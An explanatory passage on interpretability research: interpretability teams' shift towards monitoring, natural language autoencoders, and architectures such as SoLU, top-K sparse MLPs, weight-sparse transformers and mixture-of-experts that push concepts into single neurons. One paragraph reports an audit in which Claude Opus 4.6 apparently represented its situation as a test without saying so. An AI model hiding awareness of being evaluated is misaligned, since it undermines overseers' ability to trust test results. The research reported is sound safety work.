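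Some of the largest interpretability teams now give priority to this kind of result. Nanda and colleagues reported in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write.

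Lindsey doesn't say that learned features have failed, and the change doesn't settle whether neurons are better. One of the newer methods avoids choosing between features and neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation from the residual stream into a written description, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. Such a description can reveal that a concept is present at a particular layer and token, but it doesn't identify the neurons or directions that carry it.

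## Can a model be trained so that its concepts sit in single neurons?

Probes, dictionaries and attribution methods are all applied after training has arranged a model's concepts. Developers could instead choose an architecture or training method that favours one neuron per concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, features share neurons because a network has more features than neurons. If that is right, a model built this way should either lose some features or need more neurons to keep them.

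### SoLU

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP layers. The usual choice at the time, GELU, acts on each neuron separately. Their replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The softmax values sum to one across the layer, so a neuron keeps most of its value only if it is much larger than the others:

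$$\mathrm{SoLU}(4,0,0,0) \approx (4,0,0,0), \qquad \mathrm{SoLU}(1,1,1,1) = \left(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14\right).$$

In the first case, the active neuron has a softmax value of 0.95, so its value falls only from 4 to 3.8. In the second, every neuron loses three quarters of its value. SoLU also cuts $(2,2,2,2)$ to a quarter, even though it has the same length as $(4,0,0,0)$, so smaller numbers aren't the only cause. A feature spread evenly over four neurons comes out much weaker than one on a single neuron, which pushes training towards using single neurons.

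To see whether this worked, three of the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing whether the neuron came from a SoLU model or an ordinary one. They had a minute or two per neuron, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in ordinary models to about 60% in SoLU models.

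In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They rated 60 neurons from each model, so the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. They suggest that larger models may have more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

Some of the clearer neurons represented rare distinctions that a model might be expected to spread across many neurons. Three early neurons responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A late neuron was active on "st" and raised the score of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers".

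### What SoLU may have hidden

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers eliminated this loss in performance by adding an extra LayerNorm directly after SoLU, a rescaling step that subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. At every size up to 50 billion parameters, the resulting models performed like ordinary ones of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1% slower.

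Unfortunately, LayerNorm also undoes much of the shrinking that SoLU applies to spread-out features. SoLU turns $(1,1,0,0)$ into about $(0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)$, which has a length of 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the output from $(4,0,0,0)$. After LayerNorm, both have a length of 2. A spread-out feature can therefore regain its size unless a strong single-neuron feature is active at the same time. The researchers interpreted the activations before LayerNorm, where such a feature is easy to overlook.

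One researcher examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among examples that activated the neuron weakly, far more were unrelated to "left" or "right" after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded.

Elhage and colleagues took these results as moderate evidence for superposition. Performance fell when spread-out features were hard to use and recovered when LayerNorm let the model use them again. If neurons shared features only by accident, discouraging the sharing should not have hurt performance much. But they had originally added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which may also have helped performance recover. LayerNorm also seems to account for part of the gain in interpretability, since a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm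 but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure because it covered only strong activations. An architecture can make a neuron's strongest activations easier to interpret while leaving the weak ones as mixed as before.

### Allowing only eight active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) took a stricter approach in *Sparse Transformer*. They kept the $K$ largest activations in each MLP layer and set the rest to zero, so the smaller ones could not carry information. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight are active at any token. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe it from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use that description to guess which of 20 new passages activated it.

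| Model | Neurons per layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, at most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The models with clearer neurons needed a layer eight times as wide to reach the same loss, but extra width alone made neurons only a little clearer. All the models had five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They were trained on simple children's stories, so the concepts were mostly things like loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

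The researchers then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the sparse layer was associated mainly with about 20 of the new neurons, and each new neuron with about 150 in the sparse layer. One new neuron did four unrelated jobs, including predicting body parts after "own" and verbs after "they". This is more direct evidence for superposition than the SoLU result, because the features were known in advance and became mixed when a layer with fewer neurons was trained to do the same work. But it doesn't show that ordinary models become polysemantic this way, since they don't learn by copying a wider layer.

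Researchers can also test how well dictionaries recover known neurons. A transcoder with the correct number of features found output vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. Both methods missed a good deal, even though the layer was built exactly as they assume.

### Removing most of the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited each neuron's connections by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't easily collect a concept from many places or send it to many others.

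Sparse weights also make the coordinates of the residual stream less arbitrary, because rotating the stream would mix the entries of each matrix and fill in most of the zeros. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for concepts in single coordinates of the stream as well as in neurons.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activation. Circuits from ordinary models with the same pretraining loss had about 16 times as many connections.

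One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Most of the early processing happens in two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is positive on any opening quote, and the other is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. Each neuron is easy to describe, but the behaviour depends on both neurons and the attention head.

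Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable ordinary models.

In the harder tasks, many concepts in the sparse models were still spread over several units that also did other things, though much less than in ordinary models. Even in the quotation-mark circuit, only some units had a single meaning across all the training text.

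These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because GPUs are designed for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and doubt that the method will ever produce a frontier model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters in total, but only 25 to 90% of the weights in its sparse models are zero. The models also learned just one narrow task, predicting steps in computer-checked proofs.

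To work around the extra compute that sparse models need, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quote" coordinate and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. They tried this on two tasks in a four-layer dense model, and the effect was weaker on the second task.

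Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, with no task chosen in advance. They removed a weight, found where the predictions changed and had a language model write a rule describing those places. The weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao's models reliably passed, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. Only 1.5% passed in that second model's dense counterpart, and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that passes this test.

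### Experts with a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer to one neuron. For an input $z$, a gating network gives every neuron a score $g_i$ and keeps the eight highest. The output is

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } 8} g_i\, w_i\, (r_i \cdot z),$$

where $r_i$ is the neuron's input row and $w_i$ its output vector. The full layer adds up several such sums, each with its own neurons. There is no ReLU or similar function, so these are not quite MLP neurons in the usual sense. The selection is the main nonlinear step, and adding a ReLU actually made the model worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1. Scoring is cheap because each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries from two short lists, so 2,000 numbers are enough to rank a million neurons.

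This design doesn't seem to reduce performance. Schug compared models of up to 4 billion parameters at equal training compute, and the new layers gave lower perplexity than ordinary MLP layers. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the MLP parameters were active for each token. But Schug measured compute in arithmetic operations, and current hardware handles dense calculations much faster than scattered ones, so training may well take longer in practice. The model also has to store all the inactive neurons.

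The evidence on interpretability is much weaker, and comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug compared the sets of neurons that the model selected for different words. The sets most similar to the one for "dog" included sets for other animals, and sets for names were close to sets for pronouns. Replacing the set for one noun with the set for another moderately shifted the model's next-word prediction towards the adjective that usually goes with the second noun. These results concern small groups of neurons, and Schug didn't test whether each neuron has a single meaning.

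### Are ordinary models becoming easier to read anyway?

Developers have adopted two designs to improve performance, and these might also make neurons more specific. The first is the gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the gated function SwiGLU is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

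*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) compared gated and ungated networks on artificial data with 25 well-separated clusters, each with its own rule for the right answer. The paper called a neuron specialised if its weights lined up with one cluster, and called a specialised neuron monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation came from that cluster. The last column is the product of the two before it.

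| Function | Gated? | Specialised, of active neurons | Monosemantic, of specialised neurons | Both, of active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | No | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | Yes | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 58% | 72% | 41% |

The change from GELU to SwiGLU matters most for language models, and it raises the share of active neurons that pass both tests only from 36% to 41%, although gating looks very effective in the fourth column. Gating did not hurt performance here, since the gated networks needed less data. However, the networks had a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, and real text doesn't come in 25 separate clusters. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 are gated, yet Shabalin and Piotrowski found almost no neurons in them whose strongest trigger was a chosen word pair.

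The evidence is better for the second design, the mixture-of-experts layer. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons passed the same test for 20.1% of word pairs. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) had already found that features shared neurons less in toy mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones with a similar loss.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, using probes that could read only a few neurons. With one neuron, probes on the experts in mixture-of-experts models were often nearly perfect, while probes on dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Sparser routing also helped, as neurons were clearer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.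 This clarity takes no extra compute, because developers already choose such models for their efficiency, although they need more memory than dense models with the same compute per token. The tests didn't include models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which needed more memory and compute than the researchers had.

The probes had two advantages on experts, though. They were given only tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so the router had already done part of the sorting. Herbst and colleagues also tried every expert and kept the best, which gave them many more neurons to choose from. Suppose one neuron in expert 5 perfectly separates plural nouns from the other tokens it receives. If the router sends most plurals to other experts, that neuron misses them, and someone who wanted to remove plurals would have to search those experts too. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that concepts may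 be shared between experts.

They also suggest treating a whole expert as the unit. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest, and most descriptions did well at telling new passages apart. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another deals with the administrative geography of Iran. In *RouterInterp* (2026), however, the learned features that best predict when the router will choose an expert fell into about 11 separate clusters per expert, in both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. The two results are compatible if an expert has one prominent job and several less obvious ones, which a description based on its largest outputs would miss.
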